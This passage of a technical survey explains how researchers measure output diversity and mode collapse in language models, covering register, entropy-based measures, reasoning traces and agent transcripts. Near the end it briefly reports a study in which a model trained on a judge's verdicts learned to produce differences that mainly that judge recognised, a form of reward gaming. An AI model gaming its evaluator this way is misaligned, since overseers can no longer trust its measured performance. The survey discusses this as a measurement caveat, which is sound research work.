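and the part between registers is the pooled effective number divided by this. Ecologists divide the diversity of a landscape in the same way, into the diversity of a typical site and the differences between sites. The table adds a model C, which uses the same two ideas in both its lists and its narratives:

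| Model | Registers used | Pooled ideas | Within registers | Between registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The value between registers shows whether the ideas change when the register does. It is 2 for A, whose lists and narratives have no ideas in common, and 1 for C, which repeats the same ideas in different registers. It is also 1 for B, which has only one register, so researchers need to report the number of registers separately to tell B from C. If some registers are more common than others, researchers can report an effective number of registers.

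Diversity within registers depends on how the registers are weighted. Suppose two models both have one idea in their lists and four equally common ideas in their narratives, but one writes 90% lists and the other 10%. Weighted by each model's own shares, the diversity within registers is 1.1 for the first and 3.5 for the second, although they are equally diverse within each register. With equal weights, both score 2. Weighting by a model's own shares measures the diversity its users receive, but using the same weights for every model is better for testing whether training narrowed the range of ideas.

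Splitting the outputs by register also makes the samples smaller. Only about eight of model A's 16 answers are narratives, while model B has 16 narratives, so researchers should compare eight narratives from each model.

### Four ways to control for register

The simplest method is to specify the form in the prompt, for example by asking for a three-paragraph narrative. This controls register before measurement, and every output can be included. However, it does not show what the model would write by default, and models may not comply fully. Milička and colleagues explicitly asked for the same style and still found large shifts. Base models often need an opening passage instead of an instruction, but a 500-word opening also fixes the characters and subject, so the ideas can vary less.

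If the outputs already exist, researchers can sort them by register and compare only outputs in the same band. The bands can be labels such as "list" and "narrative" or ranges of Biber's dimension scores. Dimension 1 includes the type-token ratio, so comparing word variety within its bands removes part of the difference under study. Leaving that ratio out of the score avoids the problem. Like length bands, register bands work only if both models have outputs in the same band.

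Outputs in different registers can be compared after rewriting them in a common form. For example, a language model could reduce every output to a plain list of its main ideas. This is safer than expanding lists into narratives, which would require the model to invent material. But the model may repeat certain phrasings in its rewrites. If it describes every reconciliation in the same phrase, different stories will look alike. Researchers can check for this by rewriting a set of outputs whose ideas people have already sorted and seeing whether the number of distinct ideas stays the same.

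A fourth method adapts the length placebo that Liu and Shu used for online comments. Researchers would replace each output with one drawn at random from all the models' answers to the same prompt in the same register. This preserves each model's mix of registers but removes most other differences between models. If the gap in diversity scores persists, the mix of registers is enough to produce it. This method also requires the models to overlap in register. If only model A writes lists, its lists can be replaced only by its own, and any lack of ideas in them will look like an effect of register. Nobody has yet established how well such a placebo works for model outputs.

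### When a narrower range of registers is collapse

Controlling for register can hide a real loss of diversity. Suppose a base model answers a request for advice on a family quarrel with letters, dialogues and lists, while the assistant trained from it always uses bullet points. If both models give four equally common ideas in each form they use, a diversity score computed within each register will be the same for both. The assistant still meets the definition of mode collapse, because it has concentrated on one pattern where several would be acceptable.

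That is a good reason to report both parts, so that readers can decide which loss matters. In this example, the number of registers fell from three to one, while the diversity of ideas within a register stayed at four. Only acceptable registers should count, because base models sometimes respond to a request with a fragment of a worksheet, and losing that form is an improvement.

What is acceptable depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight categories and specify which differences between answers are meaningful in each:

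| Task | Example | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | Solution strategies |
| Design or open-ended problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Solution strategies |
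| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Views or perspectives |

For creative writing, the taxonomy's elements include tone, genre, point of view and structure, so a change of register can be part of the diversity wanted. For the question about Newton, putting the same facts into a list adds no diversity. *NoveltyBench*, by contrast, treats differences of style and tone as superficial for all its prompts. A comic and a solemn version of one plot could therefore count as different under the taxonomy but the same under *NoveltyBench*.

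To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues asked people whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs by GPT-4o were meaningfully different. Eleven people used the taxonomy's definitions and another 11 used their own judgement, and the two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. The verdicts of language models using the taxonomy correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the people who had not seen it. The correlation was 0.78 for embeddings, 0.63 for word variety and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier.

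The test favoured the taxonomy, though, because two of the three sampling methods used to produce the pairs prompted GPT-4o to vary the elements that the taxonomy lists. The advantage may be smaller on ordinary outputs, where two answers can differ in ways that the taxonomy does not cover. The test was also small, with only 15 pairs in each of the seven categories tested.

The taxonomy also helps researchers avoid rewarding the wrong kind of diversity. When Jain and colleagues gave models general instructions to vary their answers, the models averaged about two distinct answers to questions with only one correct answer. With instructions matched to the task, GPT-4o gave only one answer. But this depends on recognising the task, and the commercial models assigned requests to the right category about 85% of the time, compared with only about 50% for the open-weight models. For a fixed set of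 test prompts, researchers can assign the categories by hand and decide before sampling whether a change of register should count as diversity.

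## Can a model's own probabilities compare outputs of different length?

Before a language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The model will write almost the same thing each time if one token has nearly all the probability, but its outputs can diverge if many tokens share it. Researchers who have access to these probabilities can therefore measure diversity without an embedding model or a rule for grouping plots.

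The basic quantity is the Shannon entropy of the next token, measured here in bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The entropy of a whole output is the sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which addresses the same problem in estimating a model's confidence, lists averaging over tokens as a common remedy.

Total entropy and average entropy per token can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that writes 100 tokens at 2 bits each has a total of 200 bits, while one that writes 400 tokens at 0.6 bits each has a total of 240. The second model has more possible outputs even though each of its tokens is more predictable on average.

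### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the average. They picture generation as a tree in which every plausible next token is a branch. With N for the number of tokens and H for the total entropy in nats (units of about 1.44 bits),

branching factor = exp(H / N)

The branching factor is an effective number of next tokens. An average of 2 bits per token gives a factor of 4, and 0.6 bits gives about 1.5.

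Nobody can list all the outputs a model might write, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 per prompt. For short outputs, they calculated the full entropy at each step. For long ones, they used only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, which takes less computation and gives nearly the same average. The estimate rises with the number of samples because a small sample misses rare outputs. Comparisons therefore need equal numbers of outputs here too.

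Assistants usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where it could be as large as 12 for the base model against 1.2 for the assistant.

The branching factor also tended to fall as an output went on, in both base models and assistants, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more. They concluded that the branching factor falls because models condition on what they have already written, and that post-training separately lowers it.

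Dividing by length does not remove the effect of length, because the same model can have a lower average in longer outputs. A fairer comparison uses the same number of tokens from the start of each output. Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants this way, and the reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length.

Part of the gap between base models and assistants may also come from register, the style of the answer. In another experiment, a large base model wrote the answers, but a small assistant supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training works partly by steering a model towards stock words such as "Sure", which the base model already follows with predictable text.

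The branching factor depends on how a model divides text into tokens, although *Beyond Surface Alignment* calls it "token-invariant". If a text has 200 bits of entropy, dividing it into 100 tokens gives a branching factor of 4, and dividing it into 125 gives about 3. Yang and colleagues' formula therefore implies larger values for longer tokens when the total entropy is the same, although they say that longer tokens tend to produce smaller values. They recommend comparing a base model only with assistants that use the same tokens, or comparing the ratio within one such pair with the ratio within another.

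An average also doesn't show where the choices occur. Suppose one model chooses between two tokens at each of two steps, while another chooses among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both can write four outputs and have an average branching factor of 2. In a story, an early choice might determine the premise, while later ones might only change adjectives.

### Canopy entropy

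Cheng and colleagues object that the branching factor describes the width of the tree and ignores its depth. Their alternative, canopy entropy, is a total. For each rollout, they add up the next-token entropies from the first token to the stop, counting "stop" as one of the possible next tokens, and then average over rollouts and prompts. They prove that the result equals the joint entropy of length and content for a given prompt:

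canopy entropy = H(length) + H(content, given the length)

Its exponential is the effective number of complete outputs.

The length term is small. Even if every length from 1 to 4,000 tokens were equally likely, the term would be only 8.3 nats, while the stories in the study have totals of several hundred nats. Length affects canopy entropy mainly because each extra token adds its own entropy.

Cheng and colleagues divide canopy entropy by the average length, then take the exponential to get a measure they call generation perplexity. It gives every token equal weight, whereas the branching factor gives every rollout equal weight. In their example, half of a model's essays have two words, each chosen from 100 options, and the other half have ten words, each chosen from two. The branching factor is about 14, because the short essays count as much as the long ones. Generation perplexity is about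 4, because most of the words are in the long essays. Two published averages are therefore comparable only if both use the same weighting.

### Three models, three results for stories

Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. They used 100 prompts per task and 100 rollouts per prompt, and few rollouts reached the 4,000-token cap.

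The branching factor fell after instruction tuning in all 12 comparisons. Canopy entropy also fell in the first three tasks, but the results for stories were split:

| Model | Branching factor | Average length in tokens | Canopy entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.03 to 2.11 (−48%) | 350 to 550 | 445 to 454 (+2%) |
| Llama | 8.24 to 3.07 (−63%) | 660 to 440 | 1,320 to 471 (−64%) |
| Gemma | 8.68 to 2.16 (−75%) | 330 to 1,120 | 692 to 892 (+29%) |

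The lengths are approximate and follow from the published canopy entropy and generation perplexity.

Length explains most of the disagreement. Gemma's branching factor fell the most, but its stories became more than three times as long, so its canopy entropy rose. If the stories had kept their original length, the new entropy per token would have lowered canopy entropy by about 62%, close to Llama's result.

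Gemma's increase also depends on how many tokens the analysis considers at each step. The main analysis considered only the 100 most likely. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number to 5,000, Gemma's increase shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points, and Qwen's total fell by 25%. The added tokens are less likely ones, which evidently contribute more entropy in base models.

The prompt matters even more. When Cheng and colleagues put five worked examples before each request, canopy entropy fell after tuning in all 12 comparisons. The base models often continued past their answer, writing more questions and answers in the style of the examples. The base Llama's canopy entropy on mathematics rose from 458 to 2,413 nats, although its generation perplexity hardly changed (3.57 and 3.68). Most of the increase came from extra text, much of it unrequested.

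A longer story can differ from other stories in more ways, so a measure of all possible outputs can reasonably grow with length. But because canopy entropy includes this effect, it cannot show whether training narrowed a model's range or only changed how much the model writes.

### Do longer outputs have more entropy per token?

Cheng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between a rollout's length and its average entropy per token for each prompt, then averaged the correlations over prompts. A positive value means that longer rollouts tend to have more entropy per token than shorter ones.

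This length–entropy correlation rose after instruction tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The largest change was for Qwen on coding, from −0.41 to 0.61. For stories, the correlation rose from −0.27 to 0.16 for Qwen, from −0.24 to −0.13 for Llama and from −0.17 to −0.02 for Gemma. Cheng and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that tuned models keep adding information in longer outputs, while base models' outputs become redundant.

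A predictable opening could have the same effect. Suppose an assistant always begins with the same 20 tokens, which have zero entropy, and each later token has 1 bit of entropy. A 100-token answer then averages 0.8 bits per token and a 400-token answer averages 0.95, even though its later tokens are no more varied. The very low branching factors that Yang and colleagues found at the start of assistants' answers make this explanation plausible. Comparing short and long rollouts at the same token positions would help separate the two explanations.

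The correlation also depends on the prompt. With five worked examples, it rose in only 9 of the 12 comparisons, and for Gemma on mathematics it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

### Wording outweighs plot

Token entropy counts paraphrases as variety. A model that is undecided between "began" and "started" has two branches, even if both lead to the same story. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which becomes more serious as texts get longer. If each text has one plot, its entropy splits into two parts:

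H(text) = H(plot) + H(text, given the plot)

Suppose a model chooses among 16 equally likely plots and writes 1,000-token stories with an average entropy of 1 bit per token. The choice of plot accounts for 4 of the 1,000 bits. If the model collapses to a single plot but varies the wording just as freely, the total falls to 996 bits and the branching factor drops from 2 to 1.994. In a 20-token answer with the same entropy per token, losing those 4 bits would remove a fifth of the total.

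A complete collapse of plots could therefore lower the token entropy of a long story only slightly. The large falls in branching factor after post-training must come mostly from narrower wording and detail, because the choice of plot accounts for too few bits to explain them.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether token entropy is related to diversity of meaning. For each prompt and model, they calculated the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the 100 rollouts. They then regressed this distance on entropy per token, with a flexible adjustment for length. The slope was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. They conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty about tokens into diversity of meaning more efficiently.

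Most versions of this test use embeddings, which have the problems described earlier. Cheng and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, group 24 of the rollouts for each prompt by meaning. The slope was still steeper for tuned models, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.9 using embeddings, so the result does not depend on embeddings alone.

A steeper slope does not mean more diversity, however. It could also arise if diversity of meaning rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, because tuned models mostly have low entropy. Their branching factors ranged from 1.04 to 3.07 across the four tasks, compared with 1.23 to 9.49 for base models. The regression cannot rule out this explanation because it assumes a straight line for each group (on a transformed scale).

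### Progressive conditional surprise

A model's probabilities can also be used to compare responses with each other. Khoriaty and colleagues put several responses to a prompt one after another and measure how well a separate base model, the scorer, predicts each one from those before it. If the responses share a plot, a format or a favourite phrase, the later ones should become easier to predict. The surprise at the k-th response is

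aₖ = −log₂ P(response k, given the prompt and responses 1 to k − 1) / bytes in response k

They average this over many random orderings, so the result doesn't depend on which response comes last. The final value, aₙ, is the surprise that remains when the scorer has all the other responses in context.

Random characters would always stay surprising, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply aₙ by a coherence term. With h for the average surprise per byte when the scorer reads each response on its own,

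C = 2^(−h)

score = C × aₙ

Suppose ten responses average 1 bit per byte on their own, so that C is 0.5. The score is 0.45 if the last response still has 0.9 bits per byte after the other nine, and 0.10 if it has only 0.2.

The McDiv benchmark by Tevet and Berant contains sets of varied answers and sets of paraphrases, all written by people. The score distinguished the two kinds of set best on prompt completions, with an accuracy of 0.846, compared with 0.897 for a sentence encoder. On replies and story endings its accuracy was 0.724 and 0.717, slightly below the 0.738 and 0.744 of a simple count of distinct word sequences. It did better than chance on the sets where such counts are useless, so it responds to more than repeated wording. But Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on this benchmark, which may make these figures too favourable.

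In tests on artificial sets, some sets containing incoherent text scored higher than sets of varied, coherent text. With the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B as the scorer, random characters scored 0.05, paraphrases of one text 0.09, and several kinds of coherent text 0.19, which is the intended order. But sets of scrambled texts scored 0.29, and mixtures of coherent and incoherent texts scored 0.41. A base model that sometimes answers a request with an unrelated fragment could score higher because of those fragments.

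The score also responds to register. In another test, Khoriaty and colleagues assembled sets of 20 short pieces about rain, using between one and ten formats, such as haiku, recipes and computer code. The surprise at the last piece rose from 9.3 bits with one format to 77.8 with ten. This shows the method can detect repeated patterns, but a model that expressed the same idea in ten formats would also score better.

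### The fall across the OLMo-2 training stages

Khoriaty and colleagues then scored four published stages of OLMo-2 7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. They sampled ten responses per prompt at each stage, using general requests from AlpacaEval and open-ended ones from *NoveltyBench*:

| Training stage | AlpacaEval prompts | *NoveltyBench* prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
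| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop on both sets. Yang and colleagues found the same for the branching factor of this model's stories, which fell by 42% in supervised fine-tuning and 21% in DPO. But in the larger OLMo-2 13B, DPO had more effect than supervised fine-tuning (26% against 15%), so one model's result does not show which stage is generally responsible.

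Khoriaty and colleagues had to control for length, because a scorer predicts the later parts of a response better than its beginning, which lowers the surprise per byte of longer responses. They cut all 40 responses to each prompt to the length of the shortest. This left fewer than 50 bytes for 111 of the 300 prompts, which they dropped. The scores also fell across the stages with the full responses and all 300 prompts. But the researchers had limited every response to 100 tokens when sampling, so even these results describe only short answers and the openings of longer ones.

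The formula also makes the score depend on length and register. If the responses have nothing in common, the other responses do not improve the scorer's predictions, and aₙ equals h. The score is then h × 2^(−h), which depends on how predictable the prose is. It is 0.50 for responses with 1 bit per byte and 0.35 for those with 0.5 bits. A set of legal notices could therefore score lower than a set of stories even if both were completely varied. The score cannot exceed about 0.53 unless earlier responses make later ones harder to predict, so the base model's 0.481 is already close to the maximum.

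Some of the fall to 0.281 could therefore come from plainer prose rather than more similar responses. The full curve from a₁ to aₙ helps to separate these two causes, because a₁ cannot reflect anything the responses share. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the curves of all three later stages were below the base model's from the second response onwards, which suggests that shared patterns account for much of the difference.

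### Scoring long outputs

Every model must be scored on the same number of responses, because aₙ keeps falling as the scorer reads more. For this reason, Khoriaty and colleagues recommend publishing the whole aₙ curve, much as ecologists publish rarefaction curves.

Long outputs also need a long context. Qwen2.5-3B can process about 32,000 tokens, so ten responses of 2,000 tokens would fit but ten of 4,000 would not. Going from 100 to 2,000 tokens per response would also multiply the work of comparing tokens with each other by about 400, because that work grows with the square of the total length. The scorer repeats it for every ordering of the responses, and Khoriaty and colleagues used 25 orderings for OLMo-2.

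A scorer with a longer context would solve only part of the problem, because it would also have to recognise a shared plot across tens of thousands of tokens, which none of these experiments tested. Even if it could, the shared plot might reduce the thousands of bits in a long story only slightly. Scoring short plot summaries of equal length might help, because the plot would account for a much larger share of their bits. But if the model that writes the summaries reuses stock phrases, the scorer will learn those too, and different plots will seem more alike.

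## How can diversity be measured in reasoning traces?

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Traces are harder to compare than stories because difficult problems usually produce longer traces, and many traces contain the same self-checking phrases, such as "wait" and "let me check", whatever the problem.

Even the first word can change a trace considerably. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) made reasoning models begin with different words, and response length varied by a factor of up to 5.8. Traces beginning with "Okay" tended to go back over their steps, while those beginning with "To" tended to go straight to the answer.

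### Wording, method and answer

Suppose a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers of eight. How many different towers are possible? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use this competition problem to illustrate two methods:

- Put the leftover cube on top. Every tower of eight then matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260.
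- Count the towers separately for each colour of leftover cube, then add them: 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

The two solutions differ in wording and method but have the same answer. A third solution that added up the same three cases in other words would increase only the diversity of wording. Since the problem has one correct answer, any diversity of answers would come from mistakes. Open-ended requests can have many good answers, and researchers need to measure those separately from the traces. (Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing the trace did not restore the diversity of answers.)

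Deciding whether two solutions use the same method is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started with all 6,561 towers that can be built with three colours and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. The study counted this as the same method as adding up the three cases, but another researcher could reasonably count it as a third method.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees whether pairs of correct solutions used the same method. Two people judged each of the 80 pairs, and they agreed on 80% of them. Scores based on word sequences and embeddings often contradicted these judgements.

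One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and routine set-up. Both scores were much worse at recognising different methods when word overlap was above the median of 61.2%. The other reason is paraphrase. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 does not change the method, but such light rewrites pushed solutions with the same method farther apart than solutions with different methods.

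Lee and colleagues also tested *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), which divides solutions into logical steps and compares the steps' embeddings. Like the simpler scores, it usually distinguished a set with one method from a set with two. It was much less reliable when both sets contained several methods.

### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found that a model's reasoning can stay varied while no longer depending on the problem, which they call template collapse. For example, a model might write "I should plan carefully and move towards the goal" in many wordings, whatever the puzzle looks like.

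Their explanation starts from mutual information, which measures how much a trace reveals about the prompt that produced it. Write X for the prompt and Z for the trace. With p(z|x) for the probability of a trace given its prompt, and p(z) for its average probability over all prompts,

I(X;Z) = average of log [p(z|x) / p(z)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so

I(X;Z) = average of [−log p(z)] − average of [−log p(z|x)]

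The first average is H(Z), the entropy of all traces pooled together. The second is H(Z|X), the entropy of the traces for a single prompt, averaged over prompts. Rearranging gives

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Suppose four models each work on the same four equally common problems and choose among their traces with equal probability. These are the values in bits, with the names that Wang and colleagues give to the four cases:

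| Traces used | Entropy within a problem | Mutual information | Pooled entropy | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four for each problem, all different | 2 | 2 | 4 | Diverse reasoning |
| The same four for every problem | 2 | 0 | 2 | Template collapse |
| One for each problem, all different | 0 | 2 | 2 | Compressed reasoning |
| The same one for every problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

Entropy within a problem cannot alone distinguish template collapse from diverse reasoning, and pooled entropy cannot alone distinguish it from compressed reasoning. The earlier calculation for registers split diversity the same way but used effective numbers, which multiply (4 × 4 = 16 traces), whereas entropies add (2 + 2 = 4 bits).

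Template collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of a model's traces comes from templates that ignore the prompt, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α of its previous value.

### Scoring each trace against every prompt

Nobody can list all possible traces, so Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information from a batch of P prompts with several traces each. For every trace, the model calculates how probable that trace would have been after each prompt in the batch. Write Lⱼ for the log-probability of a trace after prompt j, L for its log-probability after its own prompt, and T for its number of tokens. Then

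matched = L / T

marginal = (1/T) × log [(1/P) × Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)]

The score is the average of matched minus marginal over all traces. It is zero if every trace is equally probable after every prompt.

A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is the share of traces that are more probable after their own prompt than after any other prompt in the batch. Guessing would be right 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts and 12.5% of the time with eight, the batch size in the main experiments. Retrieval accuracies are therefore comparable only between batches with the same number of prompts.

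The score still depends on length after dividing by T. The trace's own prompt is one of the P prompts in the marginal, so the score cannot exceed (log P) / T. With 64 prompts, log P is 4.16 nats, so a trace that could only belong to its own prompt scores 0.042 if it has 100 tokens and 0.010 if it has 400, although it depends fully on the problem in both cases.

*RAGEN-2* also defines a variant without the division. Its maximum is 4.16 nats at any length, but a longer trace reaches it more easily because it contains more clues to its prompt. Traces became shorter during training in all eight settings that Wang and colleagues plotted, which can raise the per-token score and hide part of a collapse. Scoring the same number of tokens from every trace would make the comparison fairer.

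Wang and colleagues compared the scores with task success across runs with different training settings. A standardised version of the per-token score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. They conclude that entropy predicts success in the wrong direction, but correlations so close to zero suggest only that it is a poor predictor. The comparison is also limited because task success does not measure diversity.

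Entropy and retrieval accuracy can rank training methods differently, as one comparison on Sokoban shows. Ordinary training produced higher entropy than training that favoured prompts with widely varying rewards (2.76 against 1.64), but it had lower retrieval accuracy (54% against 84%) and solved fewer puzzles (17% against 38%). However, a run that selected prompts by trace length solved only 16% of the puzzles despite reaching 91% retrieval accuracy.

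High mutual information between traces and prompts does not guarantee good or varied reasoning. If a model copied the numbers from each problem into one fixed template, its traces would be easy to match to their prompts even though the method never changed.

Entropy also counts paraphrases as variety. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, say it does not take the content of traces into account. Their theory predicts that DPO evens out the probabilities of correct traces, which raises the entropy among them even if they all use one method. They propose a training objective that also penalises the average similarity between two randomly drawn traces. Like Leinster and Cobbold's measure, this works only with a suitable similarity scale, which here must distinguish between methods.

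### Replacing the steps of a trace

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests which diversity measures detect when two reasoning traces converge. It uses 90 problems, 88 of them from an olympiad benchmark, each with two correct traces. It keeps one trace unchanged and replaces 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the other's steps with paraphrases of the corresponding steps in the unchanged trace. At 100%, the two traces use the same reasoning in different words.

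PLDiv, their own measure, comes from topology. It connects points that are closer than a certain distance, then gradually increases that distance. Each feature of the resulting shape appears at some distance b and disappears at a larger distance d, and

PLDiv = ¼ × Σ (d − b)²

The features can be loops or separate groups of points. Two traces for one problem start from the same question and end at the same answer, so they form a loop if their steps differ. The loop shrinks as the steps become more alike.

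The table shows how each measure changed between 0% and 100% replacement. R² indicates how well the measure predicted the share of replaced steps, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Measure | Change | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | +0.47% | 0.00 |
| Distinct-2 | −6.27% | 0.05 |
| Inverse self-BLEU | −17.87% | 0.11 |
| DCScore (how easily items can be told apart) | −0.70% | 0.25 |
| Vendi score | −4.22% | 0.32 |
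| MagArea (effective number of points across scales) | −8.51% | 0.22 |
| PLDiv, groups | −9.01% | 0.21 |
| PLDiv, loops | −59.50% | 0.56 |
| PLDiv, loops as a share of both | −79.46% | 0.56 |

Distinct-1 did not detect the change at all because the paraphrases used different words. The percentages exaggerate PLDiv's advantage because PLDiv squares d − b, so a 36% drop in a single loop's d − b lowers its score by 59%. The loop version still did best on R², which is a fairer comparison. But Ba and colleagues arranged the steps as two paths between a shared question and a shared answer, which suits a measure based on loops.

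The test also does not show how the measures respond to length, because each trace kept the same number of steps. To compare traces of unequal length, Ba and colleagues match steps by relative position, so step 6 of 11 corresponds to step 3 of 5. If one trace spends its second half checking the result, this method pairs its checks with the other trace's final calculations.

PLDiv is also limited as a measure of mode collapse because adding an exact copy of an item leaves the score unchanged. A set with 15 copies of one solution and one copy of another therefore scores the same as a set with eight copies of each, although the first is much more collapsed.

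### Planted reasoning modes

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of lost diversity on problem solving. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

HD-D uses the same formula for the probability that a word appears in a sample. A model that solves a problem in two of ten attempts has a pass@5 of 0.778, the same value as for "cat" in the ten-word example.

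Pass@k can fall even when accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) does not. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but pass@2 is 0.75 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. However, pass@k does not distinguish between methods, so a model that always solves each problem by the same method gets a perfect score.

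Nguyen and colleagues investigated why pass@k falls after fine-tuning. Their training data contained solutions to school-level maths problems, half of which reasoned in ordinary prose and half in Python code. In one version of the data, each problem had solutions in only one form, while in the other, each problem had solutions in both.

When each problem had only one form, either prose or code, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for large k rose and then fell sharply. The model increasingly used only one form for a given problem. When each problem had both forms, the model continued to use both, and pass@k for large k dropped only slightly.

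A pooled count could miss this difference, because both models might write half their solutions in code. The model that lost coverage would even score higher on mutual information between problem and form. If the problem entirely determined its choice of form, it would score 1 bit, while a model that used both forms equally on every problem would score 0. This loss of coverage is compressed reasoning, the opposite of template collapse, so researchers also need to measure the entropy within each problem.

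A synthetic task gave similar results. Two chains of equations left a starting point, and the model had to follow the one that led to a target variable. Models lost coverage when they were trained on solutions that began at the start and gave no reason for the choice of chain. They did not lose coverage when the solutions worked backwards from the target, which required no choice, or when the forward solutions included a short explanation of the correct choice.

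Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost solutions by making fine-tuned models start with a token chosen at random from the eight most probable, which improved pass@k for large k. After two passes through the training data, a small Qwen model reached a pass@8 of 0.74 with this method, compared with 0.68 at a temperature of 1.3. After eight passes, the advantage had almost disappeared (0.73 against 0.72).

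### Which linguistic tools fit traces?

The linguistic tool that researchers have applied most directly to reasoning traces is counting labelled methods at equal sample size. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by method, then calculated the expected number of methods in 16 correct solutions. This calculation is rarefaction, with methods in place of species. GPT-5.2's groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs of solutions.

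A small Qwen base model averaged 2.30 methods per 16 correct solutions, and this average fell to 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training that also rewarded varied wording kept the wording diverse, but the average number of methods fell to 1.52. About 81% of the gain in textual diversity later in training came from solutions that used the same method.

Sampling whole solutions gives long and short traces equal weight. But Lee and colleagues could include only problems that every version of the model had solved at least 16 times. This excluded the hardest problems, which tend to have the longest traces.

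The judge can also become unreliable if developers train a model on its verdicts. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for methods that a Qwen judge considered different, the number of methods fell by 18% according to that judge but by 38% according to GPT-5.2. The model had learned to produce differences that mainly the Qwen judge recognised, so researchers should measure diversity with a judge not used in training.

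*LAD* (2026) also fixes the sample at 16 attempts, but asks a model to rate their diversity from 1 to 5 and to treat differences in notation and wording as trivial. A rating is quicker to obtain than labels, but it cannot be used to compute a rarefaction curve.

*Beyond Accuracy* compares four models' solutions to 80 competition problems with those people posted on a mathematics forum. The models solved 95% to 100% of the problems. When asked for several methods per problem, they produced 110 to 184 valid ones, compared with 217 from the forum. But the samples were unequal, because the forum solutions came from a whole community and each model got only one request per problem. On 20 of the problems, two more runs narrowed the gap, raising the four models' combined count from 144 to 167 and then 177. Even after three runs, the best model had found only 39 of the forum's 55 methods for those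 problems.

None of these studies sampled an equal number of steps from each trace. This sampling works better for measuring repetition within a trace than differences in method between traces. A single step may define the method, as with the leftover cube, and a random sample of five steps from a trace of 40 has only a 12.5% chance of including it. The researcher would also need to divide all traces into steps of similar size.

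None of these studies tests moving windows either. The window of claims described earlier would also apply to steps if the researcher labels self-checks separately. Otherwise, a trace with checks of five different results in the same words could look as repetitive as one with five checks of the same result. The effect of the first word suggests that comparisons across traces should start with the opening steps.

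## How can diversity be measured in agent transcripts?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a message, calls a tool such as a search engine or a test program, receives the result and decides what to do next. A transcript records all of this, and most of its text is not the model's writing. According to *The Complexity Trap* (2025), tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of the programming agent SWE-agent. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool results also take up the largest share of the context in real use of newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

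A diversity score on the raw transcript text mostly measures the environment. If two runs open the same files and get the same test results, most of their text will match even if the model's own messages have nothing in common. An agent that repeats one search every day may get different pages each time, so its transcripts will look varied even though its behavior is the same.

Some steps are not the model's choice either. The software around RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs, requires a test after every proposed fix, so the sequence "fix, then test" is not evidence of the model's preferences.

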